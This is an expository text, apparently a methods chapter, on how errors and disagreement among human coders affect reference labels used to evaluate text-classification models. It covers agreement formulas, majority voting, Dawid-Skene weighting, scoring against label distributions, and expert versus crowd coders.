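Having the same coder relabel the data cannot reveal mistakes the coder makes both times, such as always excluding posts about stadium funding. In the image study, volunteers labelled many of the same images as the reference coder. Where the reference label was "cloudy", they chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. Scoring the volunteers against the reference treats their "obscured" votes as errors, but those votes are just as consistent with the reference coder drawing the line between the two classes in an unusual place.

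### Television advertisements and regression estimates

Researchers usually label texts to study something else, such as whether posts that accuse officials of corruption are censored more often. They put the labels into a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with a feature. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains that a model's labelling errors can badly bias this estimate even when the model is more than 90% accurate, because the errors are often related to other variables in the analysis. The most common correction combines many model labels with a smaller sample of human labels. It requires no assumptions about the model's errors, but it assumes that the human labels are right.

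Overgoor, Knight and Bart collected human labels for more than 10,000 television advertisements to study how the advertisements' features relate to the quality ratings that a panel of more than 500 consumers gave them. One feature was whether an advertisement was a "narrative", on which two people rarely agree fully. An early version of their paper, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (2025), used the human labels as the benchmark. Off-the-shelf models labelled some features badly, and regressions on their labels could show significant effects in the opposite direction to regressions on the human labels. The researchers treated that gap as the models' bias and reduced it by training a model on the human labels.

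The paper is now titled *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) and treats both sets of labels as noisy. It uses 10,489 advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. If each annotation is one person's coding of one advertisement, at least 6,800 advertisements had only one coder. When human labels contain random errors, a regression on them underestimates the effect of the feature, giving the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the human rating. If narrative advertisements really score 10 points higher and the reliability is 0.7, the estimate is about 7 points.

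A correction method that treats the human labels as the truth also moves the model-based estimate towards 7. More human labels make the estimate settle more firmly on 7, just as more texts from one coder make a measured accuracy of 80% more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. The researchers confirmed this in a simulation. In the real data, uncorrected estimates from a model's labels were sometimes closer than the human-label estimates to a benchmark adjusted for the unreliability of the human ratings. This happened mostly for the features on which people disagreed most, and these cases were hard to spot from standard validation scores.

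The researchers propose an instrumental-variable estimator that can recover the effect if a second person independently rates advertisements whose outcomes are known. In its standard form, it divides the covariance between the outcome and one person's ratings by the covariance between the two people's ratings. Random errors cancel out because the two people's errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The method fails if a rater tends to call enjoyable advertisements narrative, because enjoyment probably also raises the consumers' scores. Projects with less reliable raters need a second rater more, but they also need more labels for the correction.

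### What a second coder adds

With two labels, two coders agree on a text if both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong on a share e of texts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

of the texts. A researcher can observe A and solve for e:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement between two coders (A) | Estimated error rate (e) | True accuracy of a model that scores 80% |
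|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 5% | 83.3% |
| 82% | 10% | 87.5% |
| 74.5% | 15% | 92.9% |
| 68% | 20% | 100% |

In a simulation by the software project destiny-evidence, two coders who each had an 80% chance of labelling any document correctly agreed on 67% of documents. The formula gives 68%.

With a second coder, labelling more texts does help. Suppose two coders both label 100 texts and agree on 74.5% of them. Allowing for sampling error, e is between 9% and 22%, so a model that scores 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 87% to 100%. With the same agreement on 1,000 texts, e is between 13% and 17%, and the true accuracy is between about 91% and 95%. These ranges treat the score of 80% as exact. If that score also comes from 1,000 texts, its own sampling error makes the true accuracy uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If the assumptions hold, the model in the earlier example therefore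 probably meets the 90% standard, and with still more texts the researcher could be confident that it does.

One assumption is that the coders are equally good. An agreement rate of 82% fits two coders who are each wrong on 10% of texts, but it also fits one flawless coder and one who is wrong on 18%. A model that matches the first coder on 80% of texts has a true accuracy of 80% if that coder is flawless, but 97% if that coder is the one who is wrong on 18%. The model's score against the second coder can show which case holds. The model should match the second coder on only 69% of texts if the first is flawless, but on 80% if the two are equally good. A paper with two coders should therefore report the model's score against each.

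In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) describe a common routine in which researchers improve the coding until an agreement score passes an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can produce severely biased estimates.

The other assumption, that the coders' errors are unrelated, is harder to defend. Suppose two coders always label the easy 70% of texts correctly and guess on the hard 30%. Each is wrong on 15% of all texts, but they agree on 85%, so the formula gives an error rate of 8%. They agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, because they find the same texts hard. A researcher who relied on this estimate would overestimate the accuracy of the reference labels and underestimate the model's.

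### What a third coder adds

Three coders give three pairwise agreement rates, which is enough to estimate a separate error rate for each of them. If each coder is as likely to mislabel a political post as a non-political one, and their errors are unrelated, then

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1) × (2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1),

where e₁ is the first coder's error rate and A₁₂ is the agreement between the first and second coders. Suppose the first and second coders agree on 81.5% of texts, the first and third on 72.5%, and the second and third on 67.5%. The right-hand side is 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so the first coder is wrong on 5% of texts. The same calculation for the others gives 15% for the second and 25% for the third.

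When a researcher compares a model's scores against two people, the model takes the place of the third coder. The calculation then assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the coders' errors, which may not be true. With three human coders, the researcher can estimate the human error rates without using the model's labels. Adding the model's labels as a fourth set then gives six pairwise agreement rates for four unknown error rates. If no set of four error rates fits all six agreement rates, at least one assumption is wrong. Egami and Shin propose a test of this kind for cases with more than three sets of labels. A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because mistakes shared by all four sets of labels look the same as correct answers.

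The calculation comes from a family of methods that began with a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. Egami and Shin note that the classical version assumes there is no shared source of error, including texts that are hard for everyone. Their version allows shared errors if measurable features of the texts, such as length or complexity, account for them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) deals with repeated labels from language models that may not be independent at all. Without independence, a researcher can only calculate a range of possible values and needs outside evidence of the labels' accuracy to narrow it.

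A third coder can also break ties, which makes the reference labels themselves more accurate.

### The party manifesto data

Political scientists have relied on single-coder labels for decades in one of their best-known datasets. Since 1979, the Manifesto Research Group has sorted the statements in parties' election programmes into policy categories to estimate where the parties stand. Volkens (2002), in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, explains that in the first phase each member of the group collected their own data, and the group relied on intensive discussion to keep the coding reliable and valid. A second phase began in 1989 at the Social Science Research Centre Berlin, under the name Comparative Manifestos Project. The project hired coders, gave them a handbook and trained them with a reliability test. According to *Crowd-coding of political manifestos*, a section of the social research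 textbook *Bit by Bit*, the collection grew to 4,000 manifestos from nearly 1,000 parties in 50 countries, and researchers had used it in more than 200 papers.

Nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by a single coder, so researchers cannot calculate coder agreement from the dataset itself. For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) asked trained coders to label sample manifestos supplied by the project, and estimated how reliable the coders and the categories were. They also compared the new labels with the project's published "gold standard" for the same documents to see how often coders confused each category with others. They then worked out how those mistakes affect the project's left-right scale. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler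 set of categories.

As described above, some of the apparent mistakes in the comparison with the gold standard may be errors in the project's own labels. Such errors don't affect the reliability estimates, which depend only on how much the test coders agreed with one another.

McDonald and Budge write in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)* that estimates of party positions from the manifesto data have proved robust and valid in many applications. But they also find that, of two existing assessments of the random error in the data, one strongly overstates the reliability and the other understates it. If a second coder had labelled a random sample of manifestos from the start, it would be easier to settle at least how much of that error comes from coding.

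Both sides may be partly right, because label errors matter less when placing a party on a scale than when judging a model. A party's position is based on many sentences, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. A researcher who scores a model sentence by sentence counts every mistake. Having many categories barely reduces this problem. If the model's and the coder's errors are unrelated and spread evenly across 56 categories, a model that agrees with the coder on 80% of sentences has a true accuracy of 80% if the coder is flawless, 94% if the coder is wrong on 15% of sentences, and 100% if the coder is wrong on 20%.

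### How well papers document their coding

Readers could judge the reference labels if papers reported who labelled the texts, how many people labelled each one and how often they agreed. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. It rated quality management as good or excellent in most of them but subpar in about 30%. It also found frequent mistakes in how researchers used agreement scores and calculated error rates.

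Documentation is patchier in political science. One researcher examined 258 articles that mention human coders, published in seven political science journals between 2010 and 2024. In 150 of them, people had coded new data for the article. Of these, 30% reported no measure of reliability, 37% did not describe the coders adequately, and 41% did not explain the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it. Only 29% met all three standards. The standard for describing coders was lenient. Any description was enough, and one article described them only as "two people familiar with Chinese politics".

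Articles that used people to check an automated method did worse on reliability, with only 55% reporting it. Readers of the other 45% have no agreement rate from which to estimate e. Reporting has improved somewhat. Articles with newly coded data met an average of 2.12 of the three criteria in 2020–2024, up from 1.70 in 2010–2014.

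## Majority labels from several coders

If three people label each text independently and the researcher keeps the label that at least two of them chose, the reference is wrong only where two or more coders make the same mistake. With two possible labels and an error rate of e for each coder, that happens on

3e²(1 − e) + e³

of the texts. The first term covers texts on which exactly two coders err, and the second covers texts on which all three do. For e = 0.15 the terms come to 5.7% and 0.3%, or 6.1% before rounding. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for any odd number of coders.

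| Coders per text | Majority wrong if e = 0.15 | Score of a perfect model if e = 0.15 | Majority wrong if e = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | 30% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 93.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 16.3% |

Voting also widens the measured gap between models. For models that are truly 95% and 85% accurate, the gap grows from 7 points against a single coder to 8.8 against a majority of three and 9.5 against a majority of five. Voting helps more when a label is rare. With 50 political posts in 1,000, a perfect model's F1 rises from 0.36 against one such coder to 0.61 against a majority of three and 0.79 against a majority of five.

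In the last column, the majority vote of five coders who each get 30% of texts wrong is less accurate than one coder who gets 15% wrong. Sheng and colleagues note that voting helps only if each coder is right more than half the time. Below that point, every extra coder makes the labels worse.

Voting can also make labels less accurate than the best coder's when the coders differ in skill. The three coders from the earlier calculation are wrong on 5%, 15% and 25% of texts. If their errors are unrelated, their majority label is wrong on 5.4%, slightly more than the first coder's 5%.

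### Texts that mislead most coders

This arithmetic assumes that coders make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose instead that a fifth of the texts are misleading. For example, the codebook counts a post about a stadium dispute as political, but most people who skim it see a sports story. If coders get 60% of these texts wrong and 3.75% of the others, their average error rate is still 15%.

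| | Misleading fifth | Other texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder wrong | 60% | 3.75% | 15% |
| Majority of three wrong | 64.8% | 0.4% | 13.3% |
| Majority of five wrong | 68.3% | under 0.1% | 13.7% |
| Majority of eleven wrong | 75.3% | almost 0% | 15.1% |

Majority voting removes nearly all errors on ordinary texts but makes errors on misleading texts more likely. Majority labels from five coders are less accurate overall than those from three, and majority labels from eleven are less accurate than a single coder's.

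As with the coders who guessed on hard texts, the agreement rate does not reveal this. Two such coders agree on 84.6% of texts, which would suggest an error rate of only about 8%. The majority label of three coders with that error rate would be wrong on 2% of texts, but the actual figure is 13.3%. Adding a third coder does not reveal the problem either, because all three pairs agree equally often and the calculation gives 8% for each coder.

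A fourth coder would help a little. Four coders would split two against two on 7.5% of texts, about twice as often as if every text were equally easy and each coder were wrong on 8%. The researcher would then know that some texts are much harder than others, but not whether the majority is right about them, because coders who get 60% of the hard texts wrong agree with one another exactly as often as coders who get 40% wrong. If the coders got 40% of the hard texts wrong, the majority of three would be wrong on only 7.4% of all texts.

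Real coders do find the same texts difficult. When Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models label the same political texts, the cases that divided the students also divided the crowd workers and the models. That is good evidence that some texts are harder than others, but it leaves open whether the majority was wrong. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a collection of texts in which coders marked the names of people and organisations. Coders tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

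Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students judge whether sentences from TED talks expressed an evaluation, with two students on each talk. On entertainment talks, the two students agreed with each other about as well as any pair did, but their agreement with a senior researcher was among the lowest. There was a similar gap on politics talks. The students may have shared a misreading, but the comparison relied on one researcher, who labelled only 40 sentences per subject area, so part of the gap could come from that person's habits.

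An outside check on a small sample can reveal errors that coders share. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, a domain expert relabelled 120 items from the reference set without seeing the crowd's labels. In the example above, an accurate expert would overturn about 16 of 120 majority labels, while a researcher relying on the coders' agreement would expect only two or three to be overturned.

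### Weighting the coders

A simple majority vote gives careless and careful coders equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each coder's error rates when the correct answers are unknown. They were working with patient records in which several doctors had questioned the same patient and recorded different answers. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, compares the coders in this model to diagnostic tests, each with its own rate of false alarms and missed cases.

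The method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the coders' error rates:

1. Give every text its majority label as a provisional answer.
2. Treat the provisional answers as true. Count how common each label is, and draw up a table for each coder showing how often they give each label when the answer is "political" and when it is "not political".
3. Use these tables to recalculate, for every text, the probability that each label is right.
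4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

In its documentation, the crowdsourcing company Toloka calls step 3 the E-step (expectation) and step 2 the M-step (maximization). Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure".

The coders who are wrong on 5%, 15% and 25% of texts appear to be wrong on 6.8%, 11.8% and 20.8% when measured against their own majority label. The two weaker coders look better because they helped to choose the provisional labels, and the best coder looks worse because the other two sometimes outvote a correct label. Each further round corrects some of this distortion. With enough texts and unrelated errors, the estimates settle at 5%, 15% and 25%. If both labels are equally common, the first coder's vote then narrowly outweighs the other two combined, and the weighted labels are wrong on 5% of texts, compared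 with 5.4% for the majority labels.

That is a small reward, but weighting matters more when coders lean towards one label. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case that, moved over to news posts, looks like this. One post in five is political. Coder A calls 75% of political posts political, but also 40% of the others. For coder B the figures are 65% and 30%, and for coder C they are 90% and 20%. A and B label a post political and C does not. To compare the two explanations, multiply the share of such posts by the chance that each coder would respond this way:

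political: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

not political: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

When A and B label a post political and C does not, the majority label has only an 11% chance of being right, because political posts are uncommon, A and B often label nonpolitical posts as political, and C rarely misses a political post.

The same calculation gives no weight to a coder who ignores the texts. If someone marks 90% of posts political whatever they contain, their vote multiplies both lines by the same number, so it doesn't affect the result.

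Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to labels from crowd workers, who chose dictionary senses for 45 words in context, with up to 25 labels for each sentence. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained coders. For most sentences, the model gave one sense a probability near 1 of being correct, even for words on which the trained coders had agreed poorly.

The model's certainty is somewhat suspect because it depends on the coders' errors being unrelated. In the example with the misleading fifth, the model would estimate that each coder is wrong on about 8% of texts. It would then give every two-to-one majority a 92% chance of being right, when only 61% of them are. On the 4.3% of texts where all three coders are wrong, it would assign the wrong label a probability above 99.9%. Weighting can correct for a careless or biased coder, but if most coders make the same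 mistake, the model treats their label as correct.

### Discussion, adjudication and ties

Many teams settle disagreements through discussion, where a coder who missed something usually sees it at once. One student in the TED study marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues think discussion between the two coders would have caught this. They recommend it for later projects, although they had no time to try it in theirs.

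Nakamura and colleagues avoided such discussions. Coders who talk through hard cases develop shared interpretations that never reach the codebook, so a language model given only the codebook is doing a different task. For example, if a team decides that posts about stadium names don't count, a model without that rule will be marked wrong for counting them. This is a good reason to write down every rule that a discussion produces, give it to the model, and calculate agreement from the labels people gave before they talked.

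Discussion also can't correct errors that coders share, because they only discuss texts on which they differ. If two coders each mislabel 15% of texts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on the wrong label for 2.25% of texts. In the misleading example, they do so for 7.3%.

In adjudication, a third person labels the texts on which two coders disagree. With two possible labels, a third coder who works independently and sees only the disputed texts produces the same final labels as a majority of three, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If two coders disagree on 25.5% of 1,000 texts, this takes 2,255 labels instead of 3,000. However, because the third coder has labelled only disputed texts, the researcher can no longer estimate that person's error rate from the three pairwise agreement rates. An adjudicator who sees the first two labels is not independent, and may tend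 to side with the more senior coder.

Some teams drop the disputed texts, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. In the misleading example, the hard texts are 20% of the collection but only 12% of the texts on which two coders agree, so a model's score on those texts alone will probably overstate how well it does on the whole collection.

An odd number of coders rules out ties only when there are two labels and everybody answers. With six topics, three coders can pick three different ones. Coders may also abstain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether a language model had agreed with a user inappropriately in each of 299 examples. Two examples had an abstention, and the paper kept both because the other two people had given the same answer. That rule is reasonable when it affects so few examples. If a tenth of the labels were missing,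 a large part of the reference would rest on two coders, and the paper would need to report how many examples that was. The team should choose its rule before anyone compares the labels with the model's, because by then the team can see how each way of breaking ties changes the score.

### More coders or more texts

A team that can pay for 3,000 labels can give 3,000 texts one coder each or 1,000 texts three coders each. This became a practical choice for many researchers when crowdsourcing sites made labels cheap. Nakamura and colleagues cite Snow and colleagues (2008), among others, for the view that crowd workers cost less than experts but generally produce noisier labels, and using several coders per text helps most when labels are noisy.

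Sheng and colleagues studied whether it is better to buy more labels for existing training examples or to buy new examples. They took 12 datasets, corrupted the labels at a set rate and trained classifiers on the result. On one dataset, when coders were right 60% of the time and 100 examples were already available, more labels for those examples worked better. When coders were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples, new examples worked better. Repeated labeling also becomes a better option as the texts cost more to collect.

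Sheng and colleagues also tested which examples to relabel. Choosing the ones on which coders disagreed most did badly, because it kept adding labels to the same few contested examples and never returned to one that three coders had all labelled wrongly. A better rule combined the uncertainty of the existing votes with the uncertainty of a classifier trained on the data. With coders who were right 60% of the time, that rule gave an average accuracy of 79.5% over the 12 datasets, against 73.7% when every example got extra labels in turn. The researchers simulated the coders, with equal skill and unrelated errors, and they list correlated errors and uneven difficulty among the things they had not studied.

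Choosing between two models is a different problem from training one, and here the arithmetic favours more texts. The precision of a comparison grows with the square root of the number of texts, so labelling three times as many makes it about 1.73 times as precise. Using a majority of three instead of one coder widens the expected gap between two models by a factor of

1 + 2e − 2e².

At e = 0.15 that is 1.26, and it never exceeds 1.5. With two labels and unrelated errors, one coder per text on 3,000 texts is therefore better for ranking models than three coders on 1,000, whatever the coders' error rate. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, 2021) also recommends adding documents rather than coders per document when training classifiers with a fixed number of codings. Its example is the tone of *New York Times* coverage of the economy.

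Recent evidence also mostly suggests that extra labels per item bring diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) uses dialogues labelled by people for emotion, and measures how much a forecast of the coders' votes improves as more votes are known. In all three datasets, the second additional label improved the forecast by less than half as much as the first. With a fixed budget, spreading labels over more items was better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. The paper presents these results as specific to its datasets. In the simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, a panel of three used labels most efficiently and larger panels added little. Tasks with only two labels needed more items.

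One coder per text may be enough to rank models, but it leaves e unknown. A sensible compromise is to have several people code a random part of the sample and one person code the rest. The TikTok study did something similar, with three labels each for 950 items and one each for another 3,800.

### A consensus that most coders did not choose

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected about 58,000 Reddit comments for *GoEmotions* and had people label each with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the first three shared a label. The final dataset kept an emotion label for a comment if at least two raters had chosen it.

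Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, looked at what this rule did to the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people had labelled it, and their answers were:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

Approval was the only emotion with two votes, so it became the reference label, although three of the five coders had not chosen it. A model that answered "relief" would count as wrong.

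A label with two votes out of five is not a majority label by the definition used here, though two votes are a majority when a comment has three raters. Comments go to five raters only when the first three agree on no label, and a label still needs only two votes, so the rule requires the smallest share of votes on the comments that raters disagreed about most. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the 54,263 comments in the published data had an average of 3.58 raters each, which means that at least 29% of them went to more than three raters. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the original comments, but three or more did for only 31%.

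Kucharski also compared each rater with the consensus of the other raters and found that most matched it badly. The classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained on the consensus labels had an F1 of only 0.46, yet it predicted the consensus better than 87% of the raters did. Kucharski argues that the classifier has, at best, learned the rule that the researchers used to combine the votes. Its advantage does not mean that it reads emotions better than people.

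### Scoring against the whole distribution

The September comment may have no single right answer, in which case no voting rule can find one. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes this objection to majority labels in general. Plank separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from human label variation, where careful people reasonably differ because a text is ambiguous, the question is subjective or several answers are plausible. Majority voting removes both kinds of disagreement from the labels. Plank cites one study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Dropping the contested texts wastes data, and keeping only the winning label prevents anyone from studying the disagreement later, so Plank urges researchers to publish every coder's labels.

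The alternative is to keep all the votes and score the model's probabilities against them. Suppose ten coders split six to four in favour of calling a post political, and three models give it different probabilities of being political. The usual score is cross-entropy,

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)),

where q is the model's probability. Lower is better, and the best possible value for a six-to-four split is 0.67.

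| | Probability of "political" | Matches the majority label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 |
| Model C | 0.45 | No | 0.72 |

On accuracy against the majority label, A and B score equally well and C fails. On cross-entropy, C comes just behind A and far ahead of B, which put almost all its probability on one label for a post that split the coders. Plank lists several related measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence is cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so a perfect match scores zero, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical version of it. Entropy correlation measures how closely the model's uncertainty across texts matches the disagreement among people.

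The way researchers combine votes also affects the models they train. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares training on every coder's label with training on the majority label, in theory and on real data. The stated confidence of models trained on majority labels was a poor guide to how often they were right, and training on every label gave better-calibrated models. According to the theory, however, majority labels are more robust when the form of the model does not fit the data well.

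Plank's argument is persuasive for emotions and offensiveness, but a distribution of labels contains the coders' mistakes as well as their real disagreements. If a post is plainly political and 15% of coders mislabel it through haste, the recorded split is 85 to 15. A model that gives "political" a probability of 0.99 then scores worse than one that gives it 0.85, although 0.99 is closer to the truth. Plank acknowledges that telling errors from real variation remains an open problem, and a project with careless coders should solve that first. A research team that needs one number, such as the share of posts about elections, also has to convert the distribution into labels or weights.

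Measuring the distribution of labels also takes many coders. If 60% of all possible coders would call a post political, three chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, making the post look uncontroversial. With 100 coders, the estimated share is usually within 10 percentage points of the true one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines how many coders each measure needs by drawing panels of 3 to 100 people from 100 annotators per item.

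The need for large panels explains why some studies of label budgets reach the opposite conclusion from Barberá and colleagues. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulated raters to measure how reproducible a comparison between two models is when both the texts and the raters vary. It found that when the total number of labels is fixed, as many as 100 labels per text could give more reproducible results than fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that on two datasets, measures sensitive to the distribution of labels could detect a difference with 1,000 labels in total, but only with 40 to 100 labels per text, which leaves 10 to 25 texts. A set that small can show how two models handle coders' disagreements about those texts, but it is a poor sample of a collection of 68,000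 posts.

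## Expert coders and crowd workers as the reference

Voting cancels only the mistakes that coders don't share, so better coders may help a team more than additional ones. Most advice therefore favours experts. But researchers use "expert" for people with very different qualifications, and the meaning of a model's score depends on which kind of expert made the labels.

### What "expert" means

A coder may know the subject, may have practised with the codebook, or may have helped to write it.

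Most readers would take expertise to mean knowing the subject. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) studied Spanish news articles about a programme that paid off town councils' debts to suppliers. Coders had to decide, among other things, whether an article criticised the municipal government. For an article about Barcelona, they had to distinguish the city government from the provincial administration, which often requires recognising the politicians mentioned.

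A coder who has only practised with the codebook may not recognise the politicians mentioned in a text, but knows what the project counts as criticism. A coder who helped to write the codebook also remembers the cases its authors argued over and what they decided, even when they never wrote it down.

Students can therefore appear on either side of a comparison. Political science students made the reference labels for Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. For Bermejo and colleagues, students were the cheaper coders, and the paper's authors made the reference. The studies in this section present these people as their skilled coders:

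| Texts | Skilled coders | Knew the subject | Practised with the codebook | Helped to write it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets and news about content moderation | Political science students | Partly | Yes | No |
| Spanish news articles | The paper's authors and a research assistant | Yes | Yes | The authors did |
| Business texts | Undergraduate research assistants | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| US politicians' tweets | Three researchers with PhDs | Yes | No codebook | No codebook |

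### Coders who wrote the codebook and coders who only read it

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on business texts tested the effect of having helped to write the codebook, although they describe it as a comparison of experts with crowd workers. For each task, three undergraduate research assistants labelled a small sample separately, discussed their disagreements in a recorded call, and labelled the same texts again in a new order. When they agreed well enough, they moved on to new texts, and they stopped once they agreed well on new texts at the first attempt. Each of them then wrote down the rules, and they merged their drafts into one codebook.

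Three other research assistants, who had taken no part in the discussions, received the finished codebook. They were not recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Both groups used the same guidelines. According to the paper's main text, each group labelled 200 to 300 documents, but the appendix lists reference sets of 109 to 195 items.

On all six tasks, the assistants who had written the codebook agreed with one another more than the assistants who had only read it did. The gap was widest when they classified the intent of remarks in customer-service dialogues (as questions, commands, complaints and so on), where the mean kappa was 0.61 among the writers and 0.23 among the readers.

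This result is partly due to the study design, because the writers kept meeting until their agreement was high, while the readers had no such requirement. Some of the writers' progress didn't carry over to new texts. On business proposals, their kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.83 when they relabelled the same 50 proposals after a discussion, then fell to 0.40 on the next 49. On the final reference set it was 0.53, not much better than at their first attempt. Their progress carried over better on the dialogue task, where their kappa was 0.13 on the first sample, 0.53 at the first attempt on the second, and 0.55 on the third.

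The readers' kappa of 0.23 may matter more to someone who plans to use a model, because a model also receives only the finished codebook. If three students who read the same rules agree that poorly, the rules probably leave out much of what the writers had settled among themselves.

### Why the models agreed more with the weaker group

Cheng and colleagues then compared seven models' labels with each group's. In the table's last column, a positive number means the models agreed more with the writers.

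| Task | Kappa among the writers | Models' kappa with the writers | Kappa with writers minus kappa with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue intent | 0.61 | 0.19 to 0.43 | −0.23 to −0.16 |
| Dialogue breakdown | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.74 | near 0 |
| Connectedness, present or not | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.69 | +0.14 to +0.22 |
| Connectedness, type | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.37 | near 0 |
| Business proposals | 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.61 | near 0 |
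| Review attributes | 0.57 | 0.22 to 0.55 | near 0 |

The result for connectedness (whether a product description conveys a sense of connection) is what random error would produce. Random errors lower the score of any model that does better than guessing, so noisier labels should agree less with every such model.

On dialogue intent, every model agreed more with the readers' labels than with the writers', even though the readers' labels were noisier. The weakest model had a kappa of 0.19 with the writers and at least 0.35 with the readers. Random error can't explain this, so the models and the readers must have shared something that the writers lacked.

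Cheng and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, the term J in their formula for measured accuracy. They suggest that crowd workers and models may both lack knowledge that experts have. That is a weak explanation for this task, because telling a yes/no question from a complaint takes little specialist knowledge, and the writers were undergraduates too.

Their other suggestion, that the writers followed rules they hadn't written down, fits better. The readers and the models would then have followed the codebook as written and still been wrong by the writers' labels. The formula counts both this and a real mistake as shared errors, but the researcher needs a better model if the models misread the rules and a better codebook if the rules are incomplete.

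A remark could also have several intents at once. If the writers had learned to give every label that applied, while the readers and the models usually gave one, the models would match the readers for a reason that has little to do with understanding the remarks. Chance may also play some part. All seven gaps are in the same direction, but they come from the same 195 remarks and the same six people, so they are not independent evidence.

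A researcher could test these explanations by checking whether the written codebook settles each remark on which the two groups' majority labels differ. If the codebook supports the writers, the models and the readers made a mistake, and if it does not cover the remark, the writers were using a private rule. An expert could make this check without knowing where each label came from, as a later section describes.

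Cheng and colleagues suggest that shared errors matter little when kappa is above 0.5, because nearly every model matched the writers at least as well as the readers on tasks where agreement was that high. The evidence for this cut-off is weak, because connectedness is the only task on which the models matched the writers clearly better than the readers. The other tasks with agreement that high show almost no difference.

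They also replaced a growing share of the writers' labels with the readers' labels and measured how much each model's kappa changed. On dialogue intent, it changed steadily, by about 0.20 once all the labels came from the readers. On business proposals and review attributes, it never changed by more than 0.08. A researcher with a task like those two could use the cheaper coders and reach much the same conclusion about the models, but would need a trial with both groups to find out which kind of task it is.

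### Students and experts on Spanish news

The skilled coders in Bermejo and colleagues' study had all three kinds of expertise. The authors had graduate training in relevant subjects, two had grown up in Spain, and together they had decided what counted as a correct answer. One author answered five questions about each of 210 articles. A second author or a trained research assistant then answered the same questions about each article, and the authors discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus.

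The cheaper coders were 146 students at a Spanish university, who each read three articles for course credit. Two students coded each article. Bermejo and colleagues replaced students who failed an attention check or did not finish the survey. The students were probably better suited to the task than the usual crowd workers, since 86% were Spanish citizens.

| Question | First and second expert gave the same answer | Two students gave the same answer |
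|---|---|---|
| Does the article criticise the municipal government? | 91.4% | 58.1% |
| Who makes the criticism? | 84.3% | 36.7% |
| Whom do they criticise? | 84.3% | 35.2% |

The last two rows are a little unfair to the students, who could give only one answer even when an article had several right ones. One student might name a councillor and another the councillor's party. The experts' figures may also be slightly high, because the second reader received the first reader's answers along with the article.

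The first question has two main answers, so the earlier formula for two coders gives a rough error rate. If the coders' errors are unrelated, the experts' agreement of 91.4% means that each expert was wrong on about 4.5% of articles before any discussion. The students' agreement of 58.1% means that each student was wrong on about 30%. A perfect model would score only about 70% against one student's labels, and the majority label of three such students would still be wrong on more than a fifth of articles.

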